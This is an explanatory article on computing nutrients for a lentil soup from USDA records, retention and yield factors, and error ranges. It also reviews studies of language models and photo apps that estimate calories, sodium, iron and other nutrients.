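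Converting cups and spoons to grams requires a separate figure for each food. A cup of raw spinach weighs 30 g, while a cup of boiled spinach weighs 180 g and a cup of tinned tomatoes 240 g. If the soup recipe asked for ten cups of raw spinach and the software assumed that a cup weighs 240 g, as a cup of water does, it would count 2,400 g of spinach. Comparing this with the weight of the finished soup would catch the error, because the spinach would weigh more than the soup. USDA publishes many of these conversions. Valenčič, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *NutriBase*, describe a Slovenian system for managing food data that uses 115 of USDA's 1,923 household units.

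### Matching the records and allowing for cooking

The lentil values below come from USDA's *Lentils, raw*, an SR Legacy record. The spinach, tomato and salt values come from GetFoodFacts, a website that republishes FoodData Central, under *Spinach, raw*, *Tomatoes, red, ripe, canned, packed in tomato juice* and *Salt, table, iodized*. The calculation treats olive oil as pure fat, with 9 kcal per gram and none of the other three nutrients.

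| Ingredient | Energy per 100 g | Sodium per 100 g | Iron per 100 g | Vitamin C per 100 g | Iron kept | Vitamin C kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry lentils | 352 kcal | 6 mg | 6.51 mg | 4.5 mg | 90% | 70% |
| Raw spinach | 23 kcal | 79 mg | 2.71 mg | 28.1 mg | 100% | 70% |
| Tinned tomatoes | 16 kcal | 115 mg | 0.57 mg | 12.6 mg | 100% | 95% |
| Olive oil | 900 kcal | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
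| Salt | 0 | 38,700 mg | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The last two columns are retention factors from USDA (2007), whose table covers 16 vitamins, eight minerals and alcohol. Most other databases also use this table. USDA worked out most of the factors by weighing and analysing foods before and after cooking. It divided the amount of a nutrient in all the cooked food by the amount in all the raw food to get the share that remains, then rounded the result to the nearest 5%.

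The correct row in the table depends on the cooking method as well as the food. According to the table, leafy greens keep 55% of their vitamin C if the cook covers them with water and drains them, 70% if the cook uses the water, and 85% if they are stir-fried. A soup keeps its water, so the 70% figure applies to the spinach. For lentils, the row also depends on cooking time. The soup simmers for about 20 minutes, which leaves 65% of the folate, while two hours or more would leave only 35%.

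| | Energy | Sodium | Iron | Vitamin C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lentils, 200 g | 704 kcal | 11 mg | 11.7 mg | 6.3 mg |
| Spinach, 300 g | 69 kcal | 237 mg | 8.1 mg | 59.0 mg |
| Tomatoes, 400 g | 64 kcal | 460 mg | 2.3 mg | 47.9 mg |
| Olive oil, 30 g | 270 kcal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salt, 6 g | 0 | 2,322 mg | 0 | 0 |
| **Whole pot, 1,600 g** | **1,107 kcal** | **3,030 mg** | **22.1 mg** | **113 mg** |
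| **Portion, 400 g** | **277 kcal** | **758 mg** | **5.5 mg** | **28 mg** |
| **Per 100 g** | **69 kcal** | **189 mg** | **1.4 mg** | **7.1 mg** |

The lentils supply most of the energy and about half of the iron, and the salt supplies three quarters of the sodium. Spinach and tomatoes provide nearly all the vitamin C. A developer with limited time should therefore check the lentil and salt lines first, unless the app will recommend the soup for its vitamin C.

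The figures per 100 g depend on the cooked weight. The soup's listed ingredients weigh 936 g, and the rest is water. If the cook adds 900 g of water and the finished soup weighs 1,600 g because some water has boiled off, its yield factor (cooked weight divided by raw weight) is 1,600 ÷ 1,836 = 0.87. If nobody has weighed the soup, the software has to use an assumed yield factor, usually a general one. NutriBase, for example, groups foods into 31 categories for yield and 38 for retention. If the soup boils down to 1,400 g, its energy content rises from 69 to 79 kcal per 100 g, but a quarter of the pot still contains 277 kcal.

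### Problems with the factors

USDA's example of how to use a retention factor is wrong in two ways. It estimates the vitamin C in boiled spinach by multiplying the 28 mg in 100 g of raw spinach by 0.85, which gives 23.8 mg per 100 g of cooked spinach. But 85% is the factor for stir-fried greens, and the table doesn't list 85% for boiled greens. The example also ignores the change in weight during cooking. A retention factor applies to the whole batch, so the result must be divided by the yield factor to get the amount per 100 g of cooked food.

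Foodstruct's *Vitamin C in spinach* gives USDA's vitamin C figure for boiled, drained spinach as 9.8 mg per 100 g, about a third of the raw value. Some of the vitamin C was lost in the discarded cooking water, which would stay in a soup. Still, the 70% retention assumed for the soup may be too high. If the spinach kept only 35%, a portion would have 21 mg of vitamin C instead of 28 mg.

The table's 90% retention factor for iron in lentils looks too low for a soup, because boiling can't destroy iron and people eat the cooking water too. Iron lost in soaking water or measurement error might explain the missing 10%. Using 100% would raise the soup's iron from 5.5 to 5.9 mg a portion.

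At least one row seems to be a mistake. For lean fish simmered without its juices, the table gives 100% for calcium and iron. With the juices, it gives 80% for every mineral, although keeping the liquid cannot reduce the minerals in a dish. A short program comparing each "drained" row with its "liquid used" row would find such cases. The table dates from 2007, and many programs have presumably copied the row.

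### What common mistakes do to the soup

| Mistake | Effect per portion | Change | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching dry lentils to the boiled record | 277 → 159 kcal; iron 5.5 → 4.3 mg | −43%; −23% | The record is 70% water, but dry lentils are about 8% |
| Leaving out vitamin C losses | 28 → 36 mg | +27% | The cooked total equals the raw total |
| Reading a teaspoon of salt as a tablespoon | Sodium 758 → 1,919 mg | +153% | One bowl has 83% of the 2,300 mg daily limit |
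| Skipping the salt line | Sodium 758 → 177 mg | −77% | An ingredient has no record or no weight |
| Dividing by six portions instead of four | All nutrients | −33% | Six portions of 400 g weigh more than the pot |
| Using raw weight (936 g) as cooked weight | None; per 100 g, 69 → 118 kcal | +71% | The weight leaves out the added water |

The lentil mistake is the most dangerous because its result, 159 kcal a bowl, is plausible for a vegetable soup, so a check for impossible values would not catch it. Sodium hardly changes unless the software uses the record for lentils boiled with salt, which raises it by 15%. The reverse mistake is easier to notice. If someone enters 600 g of boiled lentils and the software uses the dry record, the lentils alone come to 2,112 kcal instead of about 700.

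The iron falls by only 23%, although the energy from lentils falls by two thirds, because the two USDA records are inconsistent. Dry lentils contain about 92 g of solids per 100 g and boiled ones about 30 g, so 200 g of dry lentils should become roughly 600 g when boiled. According to USDA's list of iron by household measure, a 198 g cup of boiled lentils has 6.59 mg of iron. The 600 g in the soup would then contain 20 mg, but the 200 g of dry lentils contain only 13 mg. Cooking would not normally add that much iron.

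A developer could therefore do everything correctly with the boiled record, including the conversion to 600 g, and still get 7.6 mg of iron a portion instead of 5.5 mg. The dry record is the better choice because USDA last changed its iron value in 2014, based on 38 samples, while the boiled value dates from Release 21 of the database (2008) or earlier. A quick way to test any pair of records is to multiply the boiled values by the yield factor and compare the results with the dry values.

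Old copies of records cause similar problems. The University Hospitals page on raw lentils lists 58.6 g of fibre per cup, or 30.5 g per 100 g, while the current USDA record lists 10.7 g per 100 g. The lentils in one portion of soup would supply 15 g of fibre or 5 g, depending on which page the software used. Neither per-100 g value is a direct measurement of these lentils, and USDA calculated the lower one from a similar food.

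Confusing salt with sodium also causes errors. European labels list salt and American ones list sodium, which makes up about 39% of salt by weight. Software that treats the soup's 6 g of salt as 6 g of sodium gets 1,677 mg of sodium a portion, more than twice the correct amount. The GetFoodFacts page on salt could cause a larger error. Its heading reads "Values per 6.1g", but the 38,700 mg of sodium listed below it is the amount in 100 g, so a program that relied on the heading would put 9.7 g of sodium in each portion. A program can catch both errors by checking that the sodium from 6 g of salt doesn't exceed about 2.3 g.

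A company can make its soup look lower in salt by listing six portions where most people would serve four, which cuts the sodium per portion from 758 to 505 mg without changing the recipe. Figures per 100 g don't depend on portion size, which is one reason Nutri-Score uses them. An app should show the weight of a portion next to its nutrients, so that people can tell if they are eating more than that.

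### How language models and embeddings choose a record

Matching recipe ingredients to database entries is hard because many entries are similar. USDA has 30 descriptions of spinach and nine of red tomatoes. Recipe writers also rarely use USDA's wording, so a cook may write "dry lentils" when the SR Legacy record is "Lentils, raw".

Newer systems deal with this using embeddings. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then compares the lists, usually by cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. *The Carbon Footprint Wizard* (2025), a tool that estimates the climate impact of recipes, uses embeddings because a plain text search would treat "minced beef" and "ground beef" as different products.

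But two foods can have very similar names and very different nutrients. For the soup, "lentils, raw" and "lentils, boiled" are close in name but differ threefold in energy. Kallakuri, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Nutri-ATLAS* and add a second embedding, built from the nutrients, recipes and tags connected to 9,991 foods. Their software combines the two similarities into one score.

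*Epicure* (2026), a study of flavour, matched 1,032 ingredients to FoodData Central and FooDB in three steps. First, rules gave points for matching words, from 1,000 for an exact match down to at most 500 for partial overlap. For each ingredient the rules missed, the software used embeddings to find up to five candidates with a cosine similarity of at least 0.80. Finally, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the best candidate or answered that none was the same food. Most of the ingredients still unmatched were specific to one cuisine, such as gochujang (Korean chilli paste), or mixtures such as Worcestershire sauce.

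*Epicure* gives 900 points to a match found only after removing processing words. That makes sense for flavour, since dried and boiled lentils taste much alike. A nutrient calculator that copied the rule would probably give both lentil records the same score, then choose between them more or less at random. Anyone reusing a matching program should check which words it removes.

*Nutrition Data Infrastructure for the AI Era* (2026) describes a more careful design. An LLM splits the description into a basic food and a set of "facets", such as how it was prepared and its physical form. The software scores each record by adding 70% of the embedding similarity to 30% of the agreement on facets. A record that doesn't mention a facet gets half credit. For example, if three lentil records all have a similarity of 0.95 to "dry lentils", the dry one scores 0.965, one just called "lentils" scores 0.815,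 and the boiled one scores 0.665. A separate search for matching words adds more candidates, and an LLM compares the best ones with the original description.

If no candidate is good enough, the system returns no match instead of the nearest food, so an app can show the recipe's total as a minimum. *The Carbon Footprint Wizard* lets the user choose from up to three candidates per database for each ingredient. That would probably prevent the lentil mistake, but few people will want to confirm ten ingredients every time they look at a recipe. An app could ask only about ingredients that contribute a lot of a nutrient and have two candidates with very different values.

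Adding text to each food record can also improve the embedding. *Evaluation of LLMs in retrieving food and nutritional context for RAG systems* (2026) turned more than 32,000 records from the Slovenian food composition database into sentences that repeated the name of the food group, so that the embedding would place a cheese near other cheeses. This should reduce matches between unrelated foods, but it would do little to distinguish dry lentils from boiled ones, since both are legumes.

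Records from different countries can also use the same word for different measurements. Valenčič and colleagues found that all the databases they imported had figures for available carbohydrate, which excludes fibre, but only three also had total carbohydrate, which includes it. The USDA figure for dry lentils, 63.4 g per 100 g, is total carbohydrate. If a program adds it to a European figure for available carbohydrate in tomatoes, the sum is neither total nor available carbohydrate.

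A system with high accuracy per ingredient can still make mistakes in many recipes. If it picks the right record 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all five ingredients of the soup right 77% of the time, and all the ingredients of a ten-ingredient recipe right 60% of the time. Some of those errors are harmless, such as choosing the wrong kind of tinned tomato, so a better measure is how far the nutrient totals are off.

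A system's accuracy on one task is also a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Kallakuri and colleagues tested their system on finding substitutes for foods, and it scored 37.9% on mean average precision, which reaches 100% only if every suitable food ranks above every unsuitable one. In that task several answers can be correct and the software has to rank them all, whereas recipe calculation requires one record in the right state.

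The most useful test is therefore on a developer's own recipes. A dietitian can choose nutrient records for 100 ingredient lines, and the developer can compare them with the software's choices and recalculate the dishes' nutrients. Even if all 100 agree, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. At that rate, about a quarter of ten-ingredient recipes would contain at least one wrong match.

### Giving a range

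The nutrient content of foods varies naturally, so a calculated figure of 5.5 mg of iron is too precise even if every record is correct. Software can estimate a range by using a formula to combine the variation in each ingredient, or by repeating the calculation thousands of times with slightly different values.

The formula, called root-sum-square, needs the standard deviation (a measure of how far values typically lie from the average) for each ingredient. USDA doesn't give one for the iron in lentils, but it lists the lowest and highest of 38 samples, 4.19 and 25.4 mg per 100 g. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the lowest of 38 samples would usually be about two standard deviations below the average. That makes the standard deviation about 1.1 mg, or 17% of the average, rounded up to 20% for safety. The 25% for spinach and tomatoes is an assumption.

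In the whole pot, the standard deviation of the iron is then 2.3 mg for the lentils (20% of 11.7 mg), 2.0 mg for the spinach and 0.6 mg for the tomatoes. Squaring these, adding them and taking the square root gives 3.2 mg for the pot, or 0.8 mg a portion. About 95% of values should fall within two standard deviations, so the range for a portion is 5.5 ± 1.6 mg, or 4.0 to 7.1 mg.

| Nutrient | Assumed standard deviations | Per portion | Range |
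|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Lentils 5%, spinach and tomatoes 15%, oil 10% | 277 kcal | 253–300 kcal |
| Sodium | Salt 10%, tomatoes 30%, spinach 25%, lentils 50% | 758 mg | 620–900 mg |
| Iron | Lentils 20%, spinach and tomatoes 25% | 5.5 mg | 4.0–7.1 mg |
| Vitamin C | Spinach 40%, tomatoes 25%, lentils 50% | 28 mg | 15–42 mg |

Most of these percentages are judgements, and someone else could reasonably choose others. They cover variation in the food and small errors in weighing. The 40% for vitamin C in spinach is large because the loss in cooking is uncertain. The 10% for oil assumes the cook measures it. If the cook pours it from the bottle, 30% may be more realistic, which would widen the energy range to 232 to 321 kcal.

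Root-sum-square assumes that the errors are independent, so lentils with less iron than expected may be offset by spinach with more. Adding the errors directly, as if every ingredient were off in the same direction, gives a range for iron of 3.1 to 8.0 mg. Some errors do affect every ingredient in the same direction, such as those from a kitchen scale that reads 10% too high.

The formula also assumes that values spread evenly on both sides of the average, but the lentil values don't. One sample had 25.4 mg of iron, 17 standard deviations above the average. It may have contained soil, or the value may be real but rare. If USDA's 6.51 mg is a plain average, that one sample raised it from about 6.0 mg. USDA's other lentil record is higher, at 7.2 mg in NutrientNorms' *Iron in Lentils, dry*. The soup has 5.3 mg of iron a portion with the lower figure and 5.8 mg with the higher, so the choice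 matters less than the natural variation.

A simulation works better for lopsided data. The software draws a random value for each ingredient from a distribution that fits the food, calculates the soup's nutrient content and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The range is the middle 95% of the results. A distribution that has a longer tail on the high side and can't fall below zero would shift the range for vitamin C from 15–42 mg to roughly 17–43 mg.

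Simulation can also handle either-or cases, which a percentage describes badly. According to University Hospitals' *Tomatoes, red, ripe, canned, whole, no salt added, 1 can*, a can without added salt has 19 mg of sodium and 36 kcal. Judging by its calories, the can probably weighs about 200 g, so 400 g would contain about 40 mg of sodium instead of 460 mg. Using it would lower the soup's sodium from 758 to about 650 mg a portion. If the recipe says only "tinned tomatoes", the simulation can use each kind in proportion to how often people buy it.

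The range for iron is 22 to 39% of a 30-year-old woman's recommended intake. Whether the soup qualifies as a "source of iron" depends on the legal definition of that term.

A calculated range covers only the errors included in the calculation. With the record for boiled lentils, the same method gives 142 to 175 kcal a portion. This range is narrower than the correct one of 253 to 300 kcal, but far below the true value.

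## Estimating nutrients with language models and photographs

A chatbot can give the calories and iron in the lentil soup without looking them up in a nutrient table. This saves the user from weighing and matching ingredients, but it leaves no record to check, so the only way to judge the accuracy of such figures is to compare many of them with a trusted reference. Accuracy depends heavily on the nutrient and on how much of the estimate is guesswork.

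### How a model produces a number

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. For each one, it calculates the probability of every possible next token, given the question and the answer so far, and picks a likely one. Many web pages list the calories in dried lentils, and most give about 350 kcal per 100 g, so a figure near 350 is by far the most probable. The answer is correct even though the model has looked nothing up. Few pages list the zinc in lotus root. The most probable figure resembles those for other root vegetables, and the model writes it in the same format, with the same number of decimals.

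Many newer models write out intermediate steps before giving an estimate, multiplying the weight of each ingredient by its nutrient content per 100 g. This improves the arithmetic, but the nutrient figures still come from the model's training.

A language model's nutrient estimate from a photo can look sound even when it is wrong. Nakagawa and Yamamoto (2026), in *Prompt Engineering and Model Selection for LLM-Based Nutritional Estimation from Food Images*, tested three of Anthropic's Claude models on about 3,150 food photos. For 79.5% of the Japanese meals, the estimated calories were within 10 kcal of the total calculated from the estimated protein, fat and carbohydrate. Comparing those two totals catches errors in a database, but most of these estimates would pass the check even if they were wrong. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, estimated 280 kcal for 17.7% of the packaged foods in one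 trial. Because 280 kcal is an ordinary value for a packaged food, the repetition is noticeable only in a long list of estimates.

### What a photo adds

A typed recipe gives the model the names of the foods and usually their weights. With a photo, the model has to infer what the foods are, how much of each there is, and what the picture doesn't show.

Models became good at naming foods early on. In *An Evaluation of ChatGPT for Nutrient Content Estimation from Meal Photographs* (O'Hara, Kent and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4 identified 463 of the 547 foods in 114 photos, counting repeats, and listed 35 that weren't there. Misidentifying a food can cause very large errors in nutrient estimates. *Performance Evaluation of 3 Large Language Models for Nutritional Content Estimation* (Fridolfsson, Sjöberg and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook falafel for meatballs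 and overstated the protein by 360%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistook scrambled eggs for pasta and overstated the carbohydrate by 1,788%. The University of Sydney's *AI food tracking apps need improvement to address cultural diversity* (2024) reports that AI food apps also struggled with mixed dishes, overestimating the calories in beef pho, a Vietnamese noodle soup, by 49% and underestimating those in pearl milk tea by up to 76%.

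Judging the amount is harder, because a photo is flat and has no scale. O'Hara's team photographed each meal in three sizes:

| Portion | Average true weight | ChatGPT-4's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 408 g | 431 g |
| Medium | 581 g | 426 g |
| Large | 798 g | 530 g |

The estimates for small and medium portions are almost the same, which suggests that the model was estimating a typical serving with little adjustment for the size of the one in the picture. An error in weight produces the same percentage error in the nutrients, so underestimating a meal's weight by a third also underestimates its calories, iron and salt by a third.

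Some ingredients are barely visible in photographs, such as absorbed oil, butter in mashed potato, sugar in a sauce, and salt. A tablespoon of oil adds about 120 kcal to a plate of vegetables but barely changes its appearance. Nakagawa and Yamamoto found typical errors of 34 to 64% in salt estimates, depending on the model and the set of photos.

### How to read the accuracy figures

Studies in this field report several statistics, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose a model estimates the energy in four foods, with these invented results:

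| Food (100 g) | Reference | Estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw spinach | 23 kcal | 33 kcal | +10 |
| Boiled lentils | 116 kcal | 166 kcal | +50 |
| Dry lentils | 352 kcal | 292 kcal | −60 |
| Olive oil | 900 kcal | 900 kcal | 0 |

The **bias** is the average difference, which is zero here because the errors cancel. The **mean absolute error** is the average error with signs ignored, here 30 kcal. The **mean absolute percentage error** (MAPE) also ignores signs but divides each error by the reference value before averaging, which gives 43%, 43%, 17% and 0%, or 26% on average.

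**Limits of agreement** show how far off a single estimate is likely to be. They are the bias plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, and about 95% of differences should fall between them. In the example they are −89 and +89 kcal.

The **intraclass correlation coefficient** (ICC) is roughly the share of the variation in the figures that comes from real differences between foods rather than from disagreement between the estimates and the reference. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. By convention, researchers call 0.90 or more excellent, 0.75 to 0.90 good, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate and anything lower poor. The four estimates have an ICC of 0.99 despite a figure for boiled lentils that is 43% too high, because that 50 kcal error is small compared with the foods' range of 23 to 900 kcal. Someone who mostly eats lentils would still have their calorie intake overestimated, even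 though the estimate for oil is exact.

Percentage errors, by contrast, can make trivial differences look large. If a food contains 1 mg of sodium and the model estimates 4 mg, the error is 300% but makes no difference for health. If the food contains no sodium, the percentage error is undefined. Some studies therefore report the median percentage error, which a few extreme values can't distort.

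**Repeat-run stability** measures whether a model gives the same answer when someone asks the same question again. Researchers express it as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) between runs or as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the answers divided by their average. Stability doesn't imply accuracy, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

### Nine models and 299 Chinese foods

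Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-based nutrient estimation by large language models*, tested nine models without photos, portion sizes, web search or a database. They gave each model the English names of 299 common foods from the Chinese Food Composition Table, in batches of 20, and asked for the energy and 14 nutrients in 100 g of each food. They did this three times in separate sessions and averaged the three answers for the accuracy analysis.

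| Nutrient | Average ICC | Range across models | Models at 0.90 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0.984 | 0.979–0.989 | 9 |
| Fat | 0.978 | 0.965–0.989 | 9 |
| Energy | 0.971 | 0.945–0.989 | 9 |
| Carbohydrate | 0.969 | 0.940–0.993 | 9 |
| Vitamin C | 0.945 | 0.902–0.967 | 9 |
| Calcium | 0.914 | 0.854–0.976 | 6 |
| Protein | 0.908 | 0.839–0.972 | 6 |
| Fibre | 0.862 | 0.702–0.967 | 5 |
| Thiamin | 0.796 | 0.588–0.905 | 1 |
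| Riboflavin | 0.721 | 0.603–0.836 | 0 |
| Niacin | 0.715 | 0.605–0.789 | 0 |
| Potassium | 0.697 | 0.351–0.924 | 1 |
| Iron | 0.599 | 0.332–0.910 | 1 |
| Zinc | 0.527 | 0.486–0.633 | 0 |
| Vitamin A | 0.486 | 0.224–0.786 | 0 |

The energy figures look excellent, and the average percentage error was a moderate 13%. But even for GLM, the model with the best overall score, the limits of agreement for energy ran from 58 kcal per 100 g below the reference to 56 above it, and for Qwen they ran from 73 below to 63 above. If GLM's limits applied to the 200 g of dry lentils in the soup, the lentils alone could shift a portion by about 29 kcal either way, more than the 24 kcal margin calculated earlier for all the ingredients together. The true margin for lentils may be smaller, since the limits cover all 299 foods and lentils are a familiar one.

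Sodium has the highest ICC in the table but one of the worst percentage errors, averaging 242%, or 106% after the team removed the foods with the smallest amounts. Very salty foods probably explain the contrast. A model that estimates thousands of milligrams for soy sauce and very little for cabbage will get a high ICC, even if its figures for ordinary foods are half or double the true amounts. The reference values list sodium as zero in 153 of the 299 foods, but meat, fish, milk and most vegetables contain some, so a number of those zeros may be missing values. Zeros also partly explain the good result for vitamin C. Two thirds of the foods had none, which is easy to estimate for foods such as rice and pork.

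Users most need reliable figures for iron, zinc and vitamin A, since shortages of these nutrients are common. Cao's team suggests that these values vary more between samples, appear less often in the text models learn from, and come in mixed units. For vitamin A, the units alone could cause large errors. The test required answers in retinol equivalents, an older unit that counts 6 µg of beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, as 1 µg of vitamin A. The USDA's current unit counts 12 µg of beta-carotene as 1 µg. If a model gave the USDA figure for carrots as retinol equivalents, its answer would be 50% too low.

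Scores also varied by model, with GLM reaching 0.924 for potassium and ChatGPT 0.351. The top three overall, GLM, Minimax and Qwen, all come from Chinese companies, and their training data may have included the Chinese table. However, DeepSeek and Kimi, also Chinese, ranked fifth and eighth. If GLM did memorise the table, it might lose its lead on Italian or Mexican foods.

Stability was high for energy (0.992), fat (0.996) and sodium (0.997) and lowest for vitamin A (0.778). Qwen's three sets of vitamin A answers barely agreed (0.236). ChatGPT had a high average stability (0.964) but the lowest average accuracy (0.711). It tended to repeat the same wrong figures, so getting the same answer twice was not good evidence that the answer was correct.

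The nine models were not the strongest available. Several were fast, cheap versions, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The Claude model was Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic already offered Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Opus 4.6. Stronger models would probably do better, but we can't tell from this study by how much. The test was also easier than real use, because the models were always given the exact food and never had to estimate a portion.

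Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting*, typed in 124 meals with the weight of each ingredient and compared the models' carbohydrate totals with those of three clinicians. All four models' averages were within 3 g of the clinicians' average of 34 g. For individual meals, though, the limits of agreement were about 7 or 8 g either way for ChatGPT-5 and −25 to +20 g for Claude Sonnet 4. People with type 1 diabetes often take one unit of insulin for every 10 g of carbohydrate, so an error of 20 g would mean two units too many or too few. Among meals with more than 50 g of carbohydrate, Claude was off by more than 10 g in 46% of cases and ChatGPT in about 4%.

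### Photo apps against weighed meals

The test closest to what consumers use came in July 2026. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) put standardised photos of 102 meals from their diet study through MyFitnessPal, Lose It!, Cal AI and Appediet. The study's kitchen had weighed every ingredient to the nearest 0.1 g. All four apps underestimated calories, by an average of 250 to 345 kcal a meal, and fat, by about 30 g (HealthDay, 2026). Thirty grams of fat contain 270 kcal, so the missing fat accounts for most or all of the missing energy.

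AI calorie-tracking apps estimated carbohydrate more consistently than fat or protein, according to Nutritional Outlook's *Study Finds Popular AI Calorie-Tracking Apps Underestimate Meal Energy* (2026). In a further analysis of more than 200 meals, they did worse on ketogenic meals, which are very low in carbohydrate and high in fat.

The apps underestimated each meal's energy by about a third. If that held for everything a person ate, someone who logged 1,800 kcal a day would be eating about 2,700. It may not hold that widely, because the meals came from a single diet study. The researchers have so far published the results only as a conference abstract. They also used the apps' estimates unchanged, whereas a user can correct the portions.

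AI tools can also overestimate fat. *Accuracy of AI-Based Nutrient Estimation from Standardized Hospital Meal Images* (2026) compared ten AI tools with ten dietitians on photos of 15 Japanese hospital meals of about 600 kcal, whose ingredients the researchers had weighed. The three best tools (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a Japanese app called Foodita) underestimated energy by only 1 to 3% on average, which was about as accurate as the dietitians. They overestimated fat by 24 to 30%, while the dietitians' average was within 5%. Fewer than one in five of the tools' fat estimates came within 10% of the true value.

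This study's results warrant some caution. The researchers picked the three tools because they estimated energy best for the same 15 meals, which makes their energy results look better than they should. The models date from 2024. Some references also don't match the text. For example, the source for a statement about Japan's ageing population is an American bulletin on food energy from 1900.

Still, both results make sense if the models lean towards a typical meal. A typical fat figure is too high for a hospital dinner, which has less fat than most dinners, and too low for a ketogenic dinner, which has far more. Portion estimates seem to follow the same pattern. In Nakagawa and Yamamoto (2026), *A Japanese-Dietitian Prompt Systematically Shifts Portion Estimates in LLM-Based Nutrient Estimation*, six models on average overestimated the energy in small dishes from a Japanese cafeteria and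 underestimated it in larger American meals. If the models do lean this way, photo estimates are least reliable for people with unusual diets, including those on a special diet for their health.

Salt is a different problem because it isn't visible in a photo. In *Comparison of Accuracy in the Evaluation of Nutritional Labels*, Hsuan, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave five chatbots photos of eight boxed meals from 7-Eleven shops in Taiwan and compared their answers with the labels. Four dietitians also estimated the meals' nutrient content.

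| | Fat, % of label | Sodium, % of label | Variation in sodium |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 123% | 87% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 | 191% | 105% | 22% |
| Grok 3 | 145% | 89% | 33% |
| Gemini | 201% | 100% | 69% |
| Copilot | 128% | 83% | 28% |
| Dietitians | 88% | 92% | 40% |

The last column gives the coefficient of variation between repeated answers for the chatbots and between people for the dietitians. According to the abstract, all five models underestimated sodium, but in the detailed results only three did, by 11 to 17%. Gemini averaged 100% only because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Its answers for the same photo varied by 69%, so a single answer could be far off.

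Eight meals are too few to rank the chatbots, and the study's tables contain at least one figure that looks wrong. ChatGPT is reported to have given 98% of the protein, 123% of the fat and 136% of the carbohydrate but only 71% of the calories, which is hardly possible because the calories come from those three nutrients. The labels may also be inaccurate. Even so, a sodium estimate that is 15% too low matters to people with high blood pressure or kidney disease, and a model that plans meals for dialysis patients would repeat the error every day.

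### What makes estimates better

Giving the model more information improves its estimates most. In *Image-Based Dietary Energy and Macronutrients Estimation with ChatGPT-5*, Rodríguez-Jiménez, Martín-del-Campo-Becerra and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-5 on the same 195 dishes four times, with different information each time.

| What ChatGPT-5 received | Average energy error | As a percentage | Average fat error |
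|---|---|---|---|
| Photo only | 123 kcal | 31% | 8.7 g |
| Photo and hidden details | 92 kcal | 24% | 5.9 g |
| Photo and ingredient amounts | 53 kcal | 14% | 4.3 g |
| Ingredient amounts, no photo | 67 kcal | 18% | 5.3 g |

The hidden details were the type and amount of fat and sweetener, the fat content of dairy products and the type of meat. Telling the model these details reduced the energy error by a quarter, and giving it all the amounts reduced the error by more than half. It is therefore useful for an app to ask users how much oil they used.

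Without the photo, the model sometimes could not determine whether a weight referred to raw or cooked food. The same problem arises with dry and boiled lentils in a database. A recipe that specifies "dry lentils" can solve it without a picture.

The last row matters most for recipe software, because a recipe usually lists its amounts. An 18% error on a 277 kcal portion of soup is 50 kcal. Some of the error may come from the reference figures, since about half of the dishes came from the website Allrecipes. For the 25 dishes that nutritionists cooked and weighed themselves, the error without a photo was 12%.

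The results, from photo only to full amounts, suggest how much a careful user could gain by editing an app's answer. None of these studies measured what ordinary users achieve. Restaurant diners don't know how much oil the cook used, and people at home may accept the app's first answer. The NIH researchers suggested combining photo estimates with traditional food records but had not tested this.

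**Weighed portions.** Guessing the amount of food seems to be the largest source of error in estimates from photos, and weighing removes that guess. In the June 2026 study by Nakagawa and Yamamoto, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a median energy error of 34 to 36% on photos of meals. The error was 19% on packaged foods, where it estimated energy per 100 g and did not need to judge the portion. Packaged foods may also be easier to recognise, so portion size may not explain the whole difference.

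Retrieval replaces the nutrient values a model recalls with fetched ones, so it should help most with iron, zinc and vitamin A, which models recall least accurately. The system still has to guess the portion and any hidden butter. Cao and colleagues recommend retrieval but did not test it. Their results suggest that a retrieval system with the right record and a weighed portion would remove most of the 13% energy error. With a photo alone, it would probably still have most of the roughly 30% error that the other studies found.

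A chatbot told to use a nutrient database can only write the kind of figure the database might contain, unless it is connected to the database. Hsuan and colleagues told their models to use the Taiwanese food composition database, and Zagaroli and colleagues told theirs to use "standard nutritional databases". A developer can test whether a model retrieves its figures by requiring a record number with each one and checking that the record exists.

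*CP-BayesNE* describes software that combines image recognition with table lookup. When it is uncertain about a food, it returns a set of possibilities. That would suit an app that lets the user choose, because the user usually knows whether the plate held falafel or meatballs.

Prompt wording can change the estimates without making them more accurate. In their September study, Nakagawa and Yamamoto told six models to answer as a Japanese dietitian who knew everyday Japanese portions. This lowered the average energy estimate in every model, by about 25 kcal overall. The median error fell by 3 to 20 percentage points for the small cafeteria dishes but hardly changed for the larger American meals, because those estimates had not been too high. An instruction to assume larger portions added 109 kcal on average and raised the median error by about 19 points. Developers should therefore test a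 prompt on weighed meals like those their users eat. Nakagawa and Yamamoto advise against using the Japanese prompt as a default.

The median energy error on Japanese meals was 52% with the smallest Claude model, 36% with the middle one and 35% with the largest, which cost five times as much. *Customized multimodal diabot GPT-4o enhances accuracy* (2025) found that customising a chatbot for the task can also help, but only clear photos gave accurate results, and experts still had to catch invented foods and quantities.

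Fridolfsson and colleagues suggest running a model repeatedly and showing the user a range. This range would reflect only random error. When Nakagawa and Yamamoto sent the same photos three times, Gemini 2.5 Flash's estimates typically varied by 40 kcal, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave identical answers for most photos. For those photos, the range would have been a single number, which a user might have mistaken for certainty.

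### How dietitians and food diaries compare

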